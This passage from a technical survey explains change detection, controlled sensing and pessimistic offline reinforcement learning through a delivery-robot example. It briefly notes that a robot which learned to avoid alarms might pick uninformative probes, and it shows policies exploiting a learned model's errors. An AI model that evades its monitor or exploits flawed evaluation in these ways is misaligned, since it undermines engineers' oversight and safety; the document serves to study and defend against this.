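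The first premise fails if the monitor has another source of information. A camera above the ramp, a maintenance report or a sensor in the floor could reveal the wear without the robot going there. Research on *multi-armed bandits* gives some idea of how much this helps. In these problems, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the reward of only the option it chose. Its *regret* is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option at the time. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2018) mentions an earlier algorithm that could also look up past rewards of options it had not chosen. That algorithm's regret grew with the logarithm of the number of steps. The paper's own method has no such access, and its guaranteed upper limit on regret grows roughly with the square root of the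 number of steps.

Other agents can serve as sensors too. *Provably Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Model Transfer* (2021) extends the divergence formula to several agents by adding up their contributions. If ten robots share their logs and one uses the ramp every day, a monitor of the whole fleet can detect the wear even though the other nine never go there. This works less well if the robots differ, since a ramp that stops a heavy robot may not affect a light one.

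The second premise can fail because some pairs of worlds are impossible. Suppose the engineers know that the success rates of neighbouring ramps never differ by more than 0.1, and the robot regularly uses a ramp next to the worn one. If the unvisited ramp falls to 50%, its neighbour can succeed at most 60% of the time. If the neighbour also used to succeed 90% of the time, each visit to it provides at least 0.23 nats of evidence. Gopalan and colleagues study changes with this kind of structure, where each change affects a connected group of locations. They also allow a single probe to combine signals from several locations.

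A monitor can detect a change in a place the agent never visits if the same cause also changes a place it does visit. For example, if damp air makes every floor in a building slippery at once, a robot that visits only the south corridor can still learn about the north one. But the robot cannot confirm from its own trajectory that the two corridors change together, because it would have to visit both. The engineers must know this from the physics of the building or from earlier data. If they are wrong, the monitor may report that the north corridor is safe when the robot has no recent evidence about it.

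### When missing a change is harmless

A robot with a fixed policy that never uses the ramp will perform exactly as well after the ramp wears down, because the wear doesn't change the probabilities of its trajectories. An alarm would alert the engineers to a real change, but it would not prevent any failure on that robot's trips.

This reassurance holds only while the policy and its starting conditions stay the same. A blocked corridor or a software update could send the robot to the ramp at any time, and by design, the robot almost never uses an emergency route. People may also rely on the monitor to learn about the state of the building. A worker who takes the absence of an alarm to mean that the ramp is sound could be hurt on it, even though the robot was never at risk.

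An unseen improvement can also hurt performance. If repairs make the north corridor the faster route, a robot that always goes south will lose a little time on every trip and never find out. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) describes extra exploration as protection against an increase in the value of a neglected option. It also cites research on problems where rewards can only fall, in which the agent does not need the extra exploration because an option that is already worse can only deteriorate.

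The share of changes that a monitor detects is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) simulated bandits with five options over 100,000 steps and combined several detectors with several learning algorithms. When a change came every 32 steps on average, the combination with the lowest regret detected about 3% of the changes, but it had 25% less regret than the same learning algorithm with no detector. When changes were about 10,000 steps apart, one combination detected 8.5 of 9.6 changes on average but had twice the regret of another that detected 7.7.

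### Experiments that separate explanations

An agent can be affected by a change and still fail to detect it, because its usual actions would have the same results under a more familiar explanation. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota et al., 2021) gives the example of an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in many different crosswinds. When one of the engines fails, the agent attributes the aircraft's odd movements to a strong crosswind and increases the fuel flow to the engines, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might yaw the aircraft from side to side, notice how poorly it responds, and conclude that something is wrong with an engine.

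The divergence between the two explanations is very small at the state-action pairs on the normal approach and large at the pairs involved in yawing, so flying the normal approach for longer adds evidence only slowly.

GalilAI is a method for finding such experiments automatically. It distinguishes factors that varied during training, such as the mass of a block, from factors that stayed constant, such as the health of a robot's motors. It is meant to raise an alarm when a formerly constant factor changes, but not when a factor that varied during training takes a new value.

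The method first looks for familiar explanations. It assumes the agent has learned to summarize each environment as a list of numbers. The *belief set* consists of the training environments whose summaries are close to the new environment's. If a robot fails to lift a block, for instance, the belief set will contain environments with heavy blocks. The block may be heavy, or a broken motor may be making a light block seem heavy.

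The agent then searches for a sequence of actions that splits the belief set and the new environment into two distinct groups, $C_1$ and $C_2$. If $d$ measures the distance between the observations from two environments, the search maximizes

$$\min_{o\in C_1,\;o'\in C_2} d(o,o')\;-\max_{o,\,o''\in C_1} d(o,o'')\;-\max_{o',\,o'''\in C_2} d(o',o''').$$

The score is the gap between the groups minus the spread within each one. Suppose the belief set contains three training environments in which lifting raises the block by 1, 2 and 3 centimetres, and lifting raises it by 2 centimetres in the new environment. No split scores above 0, so lifting does not separate the two explanations. Now suppose the robot instead swings an empty finger, which moves 30, 30 and 31 degrees in the training environments and 10 degrees in the new one. Putting the new environment in a group by itself scores 20 − 1 =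 19. When the new environment ends up alone in its group, GalilAI classifies it as outside the training distribution. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that the agent could then hand control to a human operator.

GalilAI was tested on a simulated robot with three fingers and on three simulated walking or hopping bodies, with ten runs for each combination of conditions. It did best when the three-fingered robot had trained on blocks of different masses and the researchers changed how often it received sensor readings. It detected every change in all ten runs and never raised an alarm at the original rate. In the robot's other tests, which changed the damping of the motors or the mass of the block, it also raised no false alarms but often missed changes when the new value was close to the old one.

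The results for the moving bodies were mixed. GalilAI detected wind fairly easily while ignoring differences in body mass. When the bodies had trained with different amounts of friction, it often missed a 20% change in mass for two of the three bodies. Changes in gravity were the hardest to detect, and it succeeded only when gravity was far from normal. Sontakke and colleagues compared GalilAI with an ensemble of networks that learned a model of each environment and measured how far the models diverged. Depending on the test, the ensemble either detected few changes or raised many false alarms.

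Some of the experiments are intuitive. The agent learned to test gravity by letting itself fall, which separates gravity from mass. The method is named after Galileo because of this experiment. The agent tested for wind by using its body as a sail.

GalilAI shows that an agent can find informative actions that its ordinary task would not require. But the agent has to try many action sequences in the new environment and repeat them in the training environments for comparison. An aircraft with a failed engine can't be reset after each attempt the way a simulator can. Sontakke and colleagues did not test the aircraft example, and an agent flying a real aircraft would probably need to work out its experiments in advance.

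### Choosing where to look

*Controlled sensing* is the study of how to detect a change when the observer can look in only one place at a time. The usual example is a security camera that can turn towards any of several locations. The mathematics is simpler than in GalilAI because the observer knows what each location normally looks like and has a list of possible changes.

The best strategy would be to look wherever the change is most visible. Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, extend the earlier limit on detection delay to this case. If false alarms occur on average no more than once every $\gamma$ steps, then for large $\gamma$ the worst-case average delay is at least about

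$$\frac{\log\gamma}{\max_a D(f_{a,1}\,\|\,f_{a,0})},$$

where $f_{a,0}$ and $f_{a,1}$ are the distributions of what the observer sees after action $a$, before and after the change. For the worn ramp, the divergence in this direction is 0.51 nats per visit. If the engineers accept one false alarm in 1,000 visits, the shortest achievable delay is about 14 visits. A robot that checked 20 ramps in rotation would need about 270 visits in total, because only one in 20 would be to the worn ramp.

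The formula assumes that at least one available action reveals the change. If none does, the divergence is zero for every action and the bound is infinite, as in the argument about the two worlds. Gopalan and colleagues make the same assumption and note that without it some changes could be undetectable.

The observer does not know in advance which location will change, so it has to spend some time exploring. Gopalan and colleagues' method picks a random location with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the location where the change it considers most likely would be most visible. They simulated a change at one unknown location in a row, with $\varepsilon$ set to 20%. With 10 locations, the average detection delay was 112 steps, compared with 306 for an observer that always looked at random and 30 for an ideal one that knew which location would change. With 25 locations,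 the delays were 253, 764 and 31. The method was about three times as fast as random probing, but it fell further behind the ideal observer as the number of locations grew.

The same method worked well on recordings of four factory machines. The researchers made one machine develop a fault after a minute, and the observer could listen to only one machine at a time. Its delays in detecting the fault were close to those of the ideal observer, while listening to machines at random was slower and less consistent.

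Veeravalli and colleagues point out that the guarantee for this method is loose, with an upper bound on the delay more than 160 times the corresponding lower bound. They also show that making a fixed share of probes at random slows detection in the long run. With $\varepsilon$ at 20%, only 80% of the probes go to the best guess, so detection takes about 25% longer than necessary. In their own method, the share of probes spent on exploration shrinks toward zero, and the guess is based only on a recent window of observations so that data from before the change do not distort it. As false alarms become rarer, the method's delay approaches the theoretical minimum.

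*Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same minimum with less computation. It treats evidence of a change as a reward and uses an *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm, which always chooses the option with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks each time the algorithm tries the option. The algorithm restarts at regular intervals because it would otherwise settle on whichever location had looked most suspicious before the change and rarely check the others.

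These delays are optimistic for a robot, because a camera can turn to any location at the next step but a robot has to drive there. The robot may pass through other unfamiliar states on the way, and its visit may change what it came to inspect.

### Probing at the expense of the task

Unlike a security camera, whose only job is to observe, a delivery robot that inspects a slow corridor for changes delivers its parcel late. Bandit researchers measure this trade-off by counting both the reward lost to checking and the reward lost to missed changes as regret.

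A learning algorithm that works well in an unchanging world is poor at detecting change, because it soon rarely tries the options that seem worse. Under UCB, the number of times the agent tries such an option grows only with the logarithm of time, so the gaps between tries keep getting longer. Cao and colleagues therefore add *forced exploration*, which tries every option at regular intervals, including those the algorithm would not choose. Their detector compares the first and second halves of an option's most recent rewards and restarts the learning if they differ by too much.

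Suppose a robot has five routes and ten changes occur in 100,000 trips. A detector needs 20 observations of the changed route, and each trip on the wrong route counts as a loss of one unit. If 10% of trips are probes, the robot checks each route once every 50 trips and needs 1,000 trips to detect a change. In the worst case, it loses 10,000 units to probes and another 10,000 to delays in detection. Halving the number of probes cuts the loss from probes to 5,000 units but raises the loss from delays to 20,000. Doubling the number of probes raises the loss from probes to 20,000 units and cuts the loss from delays to 5,000. The best probing rate is proportional to the square root of the number of changes, so engineers must know roughly how many changes to expect to use Cao and colleagues' ideal setting.

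Two later methods avoid this requirement. Huang and colleagues' 2025 procedure, which combines detectors with learning algorithms, increases the probing rate after each change it detects. *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) instead uses a schedule of diminishing exploration, which generally produced less regret than uniform exploration in simulations.

The guarantees for these methods also require changes to be far enough apart for the agent to observe each option enough times before a change to establish what is normal, and enough times afterwards to detect the difference. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the detectors recovered from missed changes better than the theory predicts. When changes were at least 1,000 steps apart on average, a detector that missed one usually missed only two or three in a row.

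The experimental evidence for forced exploration is weaker than the theoretical case. Huang and colleagues ran their best combination with and without it for ten million steps, with about 126 changes. On average, the version with forced exploration had a regret of 20,729 and detected 121.8 changes, while the version without it had a regret of 22,260 and detected 120.9. The researchers take this as support for forced exploration, but they ran each version only 20 times and regret varied by thousands from run to run, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

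The test also provides little evidence about neglected options. At the rates used, forced exploration tried each option less than once in 3,000 steps, yet the average detection delay was 35 steps. Most detections must therefore have come from options the agent was already using. A better test would change only the options the agent had abandoned.

### Who should choose the probes

A robot that uses its ordinary learning to decide when to probe will tend to probe too little, as UCB does, because a probe usually reduces reward and most probes find nothing. A robot that had learned to avoid alarms might also choose probes that reveal little. A schedule that the policy cannot affect is safer. If it sends the robot over the ramp on 1% of trips, 2,000 trips will include about 20 visits, and the engineers can calculate in advance which changes those visits could reveal.

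The engineers could let the monitor choose where the robot goes, as in controlled sensing. This detects changes faster when the monitor's list of possible changes is right. But if the list includes only worn ramps, the monitor may keep sending the robot to ramps while a door jams somewhere else. The engineers could protect against both problems by having the robot check every place at a minimum rate and letting the monitor choose the remaining checks, though detection would be somewhat slower.

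None of these arrangements is suitable where a failed probe does irreversible harm. The bandit guarantees assume a limit on the agent's loss in one step, and Huang and colleagues note that the worst-case regret can be infinite without one. Suppose a ramp crosses an open lift shaft, and the chance of a fatal fall has risen from 0.1% to 1%. Each crossing provides only 0.014 nats of evidence. If one false alarm is allowed per 1,000 crossings, the delay formula implies that detecting the change would take about 490 crossings and destroy about five robots.

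For a place like this, engineers need a probe that responds to the same fault with less risk. The robot could stop short of the shaft and photograph the ramp, or push a weight onto it. An aircraft could yaw gently at a height that gives the pilot time to recover, instead of during the landing. If there is no safe probe, the engineers can close the ramp to the robot and have a person inspect it before any new policy uses it.

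## Penalties for leaving familiar data

When engineers cannot safely test a route, they may have to train a new policy entirely from the log. They can first train a model to predict the next state and reward for any action, then train the policy on trips simulated by the model. This training favours whichever policy has the highest predicted reward, but a prediction can be high either because a route is good or because the model is wrong about it. *RENEW* (2026) points out that a policy that plans in a learned model will find and exploit the model's unreliable transitions.

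Most offline methods therefore add *pessimism*, which means planning as if poorly known states and actions were bad. Many do this by building a novelty score into the agent's objective, so the score affects what the policy learns to do. A monitor only reacts to the policy's behavior.

### A shortcut that exists only in the model

Suppose a delivery earns 10 points minus one for each minute it takes. The north corridor takes four minutes, so it earns 6. In the log, the robot has always moved forward when its path looked clear, so the model predicts that it can squeeze between two shelves in the side aisle and deliver in two minutes, for 8 points. The gap is too narrow, so the robot would get stuck and lose 20 points, but a policy trained in the model will choose the gap on every trip.

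A robot that learned by trial would get stuck once and lower its estimate. An offline learner gets no such correction before deployment.

This can happen even if the model's errors average zero. Training compares many policies, and the one with the highest prediction is likely to be one that the model overestimates, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for simulated walking robots in a learned model without any safeguard. The policies often matched those from the best earlier offline methods that used no model. But in three of the four tasks, performance in the true environment could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of training, which suggests that the policies had begun to exploit the model's errors.

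### Ending the trip

MOReL, short for model-based offline reinforcement learning, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known only if the learner can guarantee that the model's distribution over next states is within a distance $\alpha$ of the true one. All other pairs are unknown, even if the model predicts them accurately. In the model, every unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step.

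HALT is worth $-\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, or −100 if $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\kappa$ is 1. The paper's main theorem sets $\kappa$ equal to $R_{\max}$, the largest possible reward magnitude, so HALT is as bad as the worst possible future. If the detector flags the gap between the shelves, the imagined trip ends there and the plan no longer earns the predicted 8 points.

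Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this pessimistic model can exceed its true value only by two error terms. One reflects mistakes about the starting states. The other is

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha.$$

The guarantee is useful only if the model is very accurate. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $R_{\max}$ is 1, all values lie between −100 and 100, so two values can differ by at most 200. An $\alpha$ of 1% makes the error term 198, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Reducing the term to about 2 would require an $\alpha$ of 0.01%.

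Pessimism also lowers the return when the best policy uses unknown actions. The loss can be as large as $\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E[\gamma^{T}]$, where $T$ is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With the same numbers, this bound is 73 if the first unknown action comes at step 100 and 1.3 if it comes at step 500. Kidambi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can do much better.

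The log does not contain the environment's true dynamics, so nobody can measure how far the model is from them. The practical version of MOReL instead trains four networks and labels a state-action pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold, which the engineers have to choose.

### Charging for uncertainty

MOPO, or model-based offline policy optimization, lets the imagined trip continue but charges the agent for uncertainty. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward with

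$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the price. Suppose $u$ is 0.9 for the gap and close to zero for the north corridor. If $\lambda$ is 3, the gap's value falls from 8 to 5.3 and the robot goes north. If $\lambda$ is 2, it falls only to 6.2 and the robot still drives into the shelves.

MOPO's penalty is more flexible than MOReL's HALT. If only the first two metres of a side aisle are unfamiliar, the MOPO agent is penalized for those two metres and continues, while the MOReL agent's imagined trip ends. Otherwise the two methods are similar in practice. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOReL's pessimistic model as much like MOPO's, with an added rule that ends the trip when the networks disagree strongly.

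MOPO's guarantee starts from an exact formula for the gap between predicted and true *returns*, the discounted sums of rewards. The gap is the discounted sum, over the steps of a simulated trip, of the difference in value between the model's predicted next state and the state the agent would really reach. If $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the model's error at every state and action, and $\lambda$ is large enough that $\lambda u(s,a)$ bounds the resulting difference in value, then the total penalty is at least as large as the gap, and the penalized return never exceeds the true return.

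Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the true return of policy $\pi$, and let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the total uncertainty it meets in the model. The policy $\hat\pi$ that maximizes the penalized return satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi}\big\{\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}.$$

The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate a good policy's return by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u$, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. If some policy truly earns 10 and its penalties total 1.5, the learned policy earns at least 7. The policy that produced the log should have small penalties, so the learned policy should do at least about as well as that one.

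Yu and colleagues' program does not compute a $u$ with this property. It trains several networks that each predict a next state and a standard deviation, and it uses the largest standard deviation as $u$. This measures how much noise the networks predict, rather than how much their predictions disagree. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and report that it works well enough in practice. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents $r-\lambda u$ as the generic form of the penalty but describes $u$ as ensemble disagreement.

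An agent trained with the penalty can still outperform the behaviour in its data. In one test, the log came from a simulated two-legged robot that had learned to run, and the researchers changed the reward so that it also favoured jumping. The best logged trip scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO averaged 4,017, and the same algorithm without the penalty averaged 2,971. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead. The best logged trip scored 2,312, MOPO averaged 2,531, and the unpenalized version averaged 14.

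### Lowering the value of unseen actions

An agent can make the same mistake without a model. *Q-learning* estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. One variant moves each estimate towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next logged state and $a'$ is the action that the new policy would take there. If the log never shows $a'$ in that state, no data correct the estimate $Q(s',a')$. If that estimate is too high, the policy is more likely to choose $a'$, and the error then spreads to earlier states.

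Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions the new policy favours and raises the values of logged actions:

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(s,a)-\mathbb E_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}\,Q(s,a)\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\hat\pi_\beta$ gives the frequencies of actions in the log, and $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the correction. If the agent stores its values in a simple table, each update gives

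$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Suppose again that 5% of logged trips go south and the new policy goes south on 60% of trips. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the update lowers the value of going south by 1.1 and raises the value of going north by 0.06. The average value under the new policy falls by 0.64. The estimate for north may therefore be too high even though the update lowers the estimate for the policy as a whole. Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value at any logged state.

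The proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the log at each logged state. If an action never appears, the ratio is infinite, and the action's value would fall without limit if it were stored in a table. A neural network gives similar actions similar values, which can keep that value from falling as far.

Conservative Q-learning helped most when the log mixed good and bad behaviour. On a log of random and expert movements by a simulated walker, it scored 91, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The best of the other methods scored 3. On a log from a single half-trained walker, it scored 79, slightly below the best earlier method, which scored 81.

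Too much pessimism can also limit an agent's performance. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this pessimism by updating from several consecutive logged steps, which moves the estimates towards the value of the policy that produced the log. Pessimism can keep an agent near its data even when the rewards are wrong, an effect known as the survival instinct. But lowering the value of an action in a logged state doesn't ensure that the agent will stay among such states afterwards, the problem that Lyapunov density models address.

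### One miss among 300 actions

The guarantees for MOReL and MOPO require the uncertainty estimate to be large enough wherever the model is wrong, so a detector that is only usually right is insufficient.

Suppose a model overestimates 300 unknown actions, and each looks better than anything in the log. The detector misses each of them independently with a probability of 1%. The chance that it misses at least one is

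$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

The planner will then choose a missed action, because the penalties have lowered the others' scores. The 1% miss rate applies to actions drawn at random, not those the planner chooses. Keeping the chance of any miss below 5% would require a detector that misses only about one such action in 5,800.

Real misses are seldom independent, because a network that is wrong about one action tends to be wrong about similar ones. If the detector either misses all 300 actions or catches them all, the chance of at least one miss is only 1%. The true figure for a given robot could lie anywhere between 1% and the figure for independent misses.

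*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a weaker assumption about the uncertainty estimate, which must bound the error only inside a region treated as safe. Outside this region, the method assigns the largest possible loss and ends the simulated trajectory. The resulting bound is valid everywhere if that assumption holds, but a planner would still favour a bad action wrongly included in the region.

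### How well penalties track errors

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared penalties with the true errors of learned models. They first trained models on logs from one policy and tested them on logs from others. This test is easy in one respect, because nobody chose the other policies for their ability to exploit the model.

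For a harder test, the researchers trained policies in the model without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They recorded these policies' imagined trips, then loaded each imagined state and action into the true simulator to see what would have happened next. The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and error, which is 1 if the penalty ranks all transitions in order of error and 0 if it has no tendency to do so.

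| Penalty | Runner, other logs | Runner, exploitative trips | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploitative trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The ensemble standard deviation combines predicted noise with disagreement. On the trips where accuracy mattered most, all three penalties became much less accurate for the two-legged runner but not for the one-legged hopper. Two other penalties from earlier work had correlations close to zero for the runner in both tests.

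A rank correlation of 0.61 between penalty and error is useful, but it is far from showing that the penalty bounds the error. If penalties and errors roughly followed bell curves, the penalty would put about 72% of pairs of transitions in the right order. Even a perfect correlation would not establish that the penalty was large enough, since halving every penalty would leave the correlation unchanged.

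Large errors came in spikes, and an imagined trip could return to realistic states afterwards, so Lu and colleagues also tested how well the penalties detected the largest errors. For the top 1% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 93%, but its average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are real as the threshold varies, was only 25%. Because these errors are rare, the detector is again unreliable as an alarm despite its high AUROC.

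The penalties detected model error better than distance from the logged data. For the top 10% of cases, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 90% for model error and 79% for distance from the nearest logged pair. This helps a planner, which can use an unfamiliar route if the model predicts it correctly, but it is a drawback for engineers who also want to use the penalty as a novelty score, because it can be low far from the reference data.

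The weight on the uncertainty penalty, $\lambda$, is also hard to choose. When Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings on 12 logs, the best $\lambda$ ranged from 0.21 to 39, partly because they also varied the type of penalty. The tuned versions averaged 65 points, while MOPO with its original settings averaged 34. A single procedure that adjusted $\lambda$ during training, applied unchanged to all 12 logs, averaged 49. A penalty's success in a benchmark may therefore depend on tuning that would be hard to do for a robot nobody can safely test.

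### Collapse under a perfect model

If penalties work by protecting the agent from model errors, a better model should help. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and similar methods became zero.

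The table averages results over three logs for each simulated robot. The penalized method is MOBILE, one of the strongest at the time. Under the true simulator, any other method that relies on such a penalty gets the same results as MOBILE.

| Robot | Penalized method, learned model | Penalized method, true simulator | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 85 | 76 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 103 |
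| Walker | 98 | 8 | 97 |

In the worst case, the hopper's score fell from 112.6 to 6.1 because of the length of the imagined trips. These methods start each trip from a logged state and cut it off, typically after one to five steps, to stop small errors from building up.

Suppose imagined trips last five steps, and the far end of the side aisle is exactly five steps from the nearest logged state. A trip can reach the far end only on its last step. Training uses the far end's estimated value to update the estimate for the step before it, but never updates the far end's own estimate. Sims and colleagues call such a place an *edge-of-reach* state. If its initial estimate happens to be too high, more imagined trips won't correct it.

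The error can also grow. A network gives neighbouring states similar values, so raising the value of the step before the edge may also raise the value of the edge. If the edge's value always stayed 2% above that of the step before it and $\gamma$ were 0.99, each update would multiply the value by $0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$. After 1,000 updates, it would be about 17,000 times as large.

In experiments with a learned model and no penalty, estimated values grew beyond $10^{10}$. Exaggerated rewards could not explain this, because with $\gamma$ at 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step. The model's rewards averaged between 2 and 5 and were no higher than the true ones.

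Sims and colleagues then isolated the problem in a simple world where an agent moves around a plane. They used the true dynamics but cut trips off after 10 steps instead of 30. The agent improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began aiming for places it had never tried. After about 160 rounds it got to edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. By the end of training, it ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge. When the researchers inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of training states, the agent learned normally.

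The training rule makes actions with high estimated values more likely, and the highest estimates happened to be for states at the edge of the agent's reach, where training never corrected them. The agent has been described as appearing to "seek out" these states, but this is not evidence of intent. It needs no representation of the missing feedback to behave this way, and correcting the estimates was enough to stop the behaviour.

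Reach-aware value learning (RAVL) addresses the edge-of-reach problem by training several value networks and using the lowest of their estimates as the target. Suppose ten networks give a well-trained state values between 9.8 and 10.2, and an edge-of-reach state values between −40 and 60. The lowest estimates are 9.8 and −40, so the agent loses little at the well-trained state and has no reason to go to the edge-of-reach state. An extra training term keeps the networks different from each other. Most tasks needed ten networks, and one needed 30.

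RAVL is still pessimistic, but it responds to uncertainty about values instead of uncertainty about the next state. The two tend to rise together far from the logged data. In three tests, MOPO's penalty correlated with the disagreement among RAVL's value networks at 0.27, 0.43 and 0.49. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties had mostly been preventing the edge-of-reach problem by accident.

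That conclusion applies best to benchmarks like these, where the models predict short trips accurately. RAVL does not correct errors in the model, and on tasks with camera images the researchers got better results by also keeping a penalty for those errors. Collapse is a danger when the model gradually improves and the penalty shrinks while the trips remain short. Accuracy itself is not harmful, since engineers who knew their model was perfect could run every imagined trip to its end, which would remove the edge.

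### Longer trips instead of penalties

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, argue that an agent may not need a penalty. They begin with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the log contains only plays of that machine. The networks' estimates for the second machine are about ten times as uncertain as those for the first, so a large enough penalty makes the agent play the first machine forever.

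Their alternative treats each network in an ensemble as a possible version of the world and trains a policy to do well on average across them. The policy has a memory, so it can try the second machine after deployment and respond to the result. Suppose it spends 10 of its 100 plays on this trial. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the agent stays with it and wins about 90 times, compared with 50 for the penalized agent. If it pays out 10% of the time, the agent goes back to the first machine and wins about 46 times. The gambler risks losing about 4 wins for a chance to gain about 40, but a robot next to an open lift shaft may not survive its first try.

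Removing the penalty brings back overestimated values, and Ni and colleagues control these with much longer imagined trips. A trip of $H$ steps gives the training target

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{j}\,\hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^{H}\,Q(\text{final state}),$$

in which $\hat r$ is a predicted reward. Suppose the final state's value is too high by 100. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the error adds 95 to the target after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and 0.6 after 512 steps. The target depends more on the model's predicted rewards as the trip gets longer, so model errors become the main concern.

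The algorithm, NEUBAY, still uses ensemble disagreement to limit those errors. It cuts off an imagined trip when disagreement passes a threshold, but it does not penalize the agent for reaching that point. Training uses the estimated value of the last state, whereas MOReL would send the agent to HALT. Trips typically last 64 to 512 steps, and versions with short trips failed because they severely overestimated values.

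Across 33 logs, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and beat the previous best results on seven. It did best on logs of poor behaviour, and on logs of mediocre behaviour that covered a moderate range of states and actions. A policy has the most to gain from leaving its data in these cases. The results weaken the case for penalizing uncertainty by default but not for detecting it, since NEUBAY relies on the detector to determine when to end a simulated rollout.

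### Where to trust a model

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) instead applies pessimism to a set of complete models of the world. For each action, the agent ranks the models by the value they predict, keeps the lowest few and gives the most weight to the lowest. Suppose five models predict values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for a shortcut. Keeping the lowest three with one choice of weights gives an estimate of about 2.9, compared with an average of 6 for all five.

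The method achieved the best results on several benchmarks. Its estimate is a strict lower bound on the true return only if the ensemble almost surely contains the true dynamics. Lin and colleagues consider this realistic when the data have good coverage and the initial pool of models is large. But if every model wrongly predicts that the robot will fit between the shelves, even a plan based on the most pessimistic model will direct the robot into the gap.

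Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, restrict where the agent uses its model. They stop an imagined rollout when it leaves the region of states and actions where epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold. They also stop it when the total information lost by the model over all steps passes a second threshold. A rollout can therefore end because of one very uncertain step or many slightly uncertain ones.

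In their main examples, unlike in offline learning, the robot keeps collecting data. The Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over easily, drives for a while, and then the researchers retrain the model and the policy before it drives again. After 11 minutes of real driving, its policy raced substantially better than a conventional controller. The region where the model is certain typically grows as data accumulate, so caution at the start need not limit the robot permanently.

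The same idea can help a robot explore more safely. A method called Dyna-SAuR trains a filter that replaces a proposed action with the nearest one that should avoid both failures and uncertain regions. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that it reduced failures by a factor of about 100 compared with methods that only limit failures on average. The method has no rigorous guarantee, and it assumes the ensemble is unbiased where uncertainty is low. If all the networks learned the same wrong prediction about a narrow gap, they would agree, and the filter would let the robot drive into it.

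## Keeping a whole trajectory familiar

A robot can choose a familiar action at every step and still end up somewhere it has never been. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes a similar problem with obstacles: a drone flies straight ahead as long as its next position is clear, and by the time a tree blocks that position, the drone is too close to turn. Kang calls the positions just before the crash *irrecoverable* because, although they are safe in themselves, every action available there eventually leads to a crash. A familiar state can also be irrecoverable, if every path from it leads to states that the log barely covers.

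### Two paths from one junction

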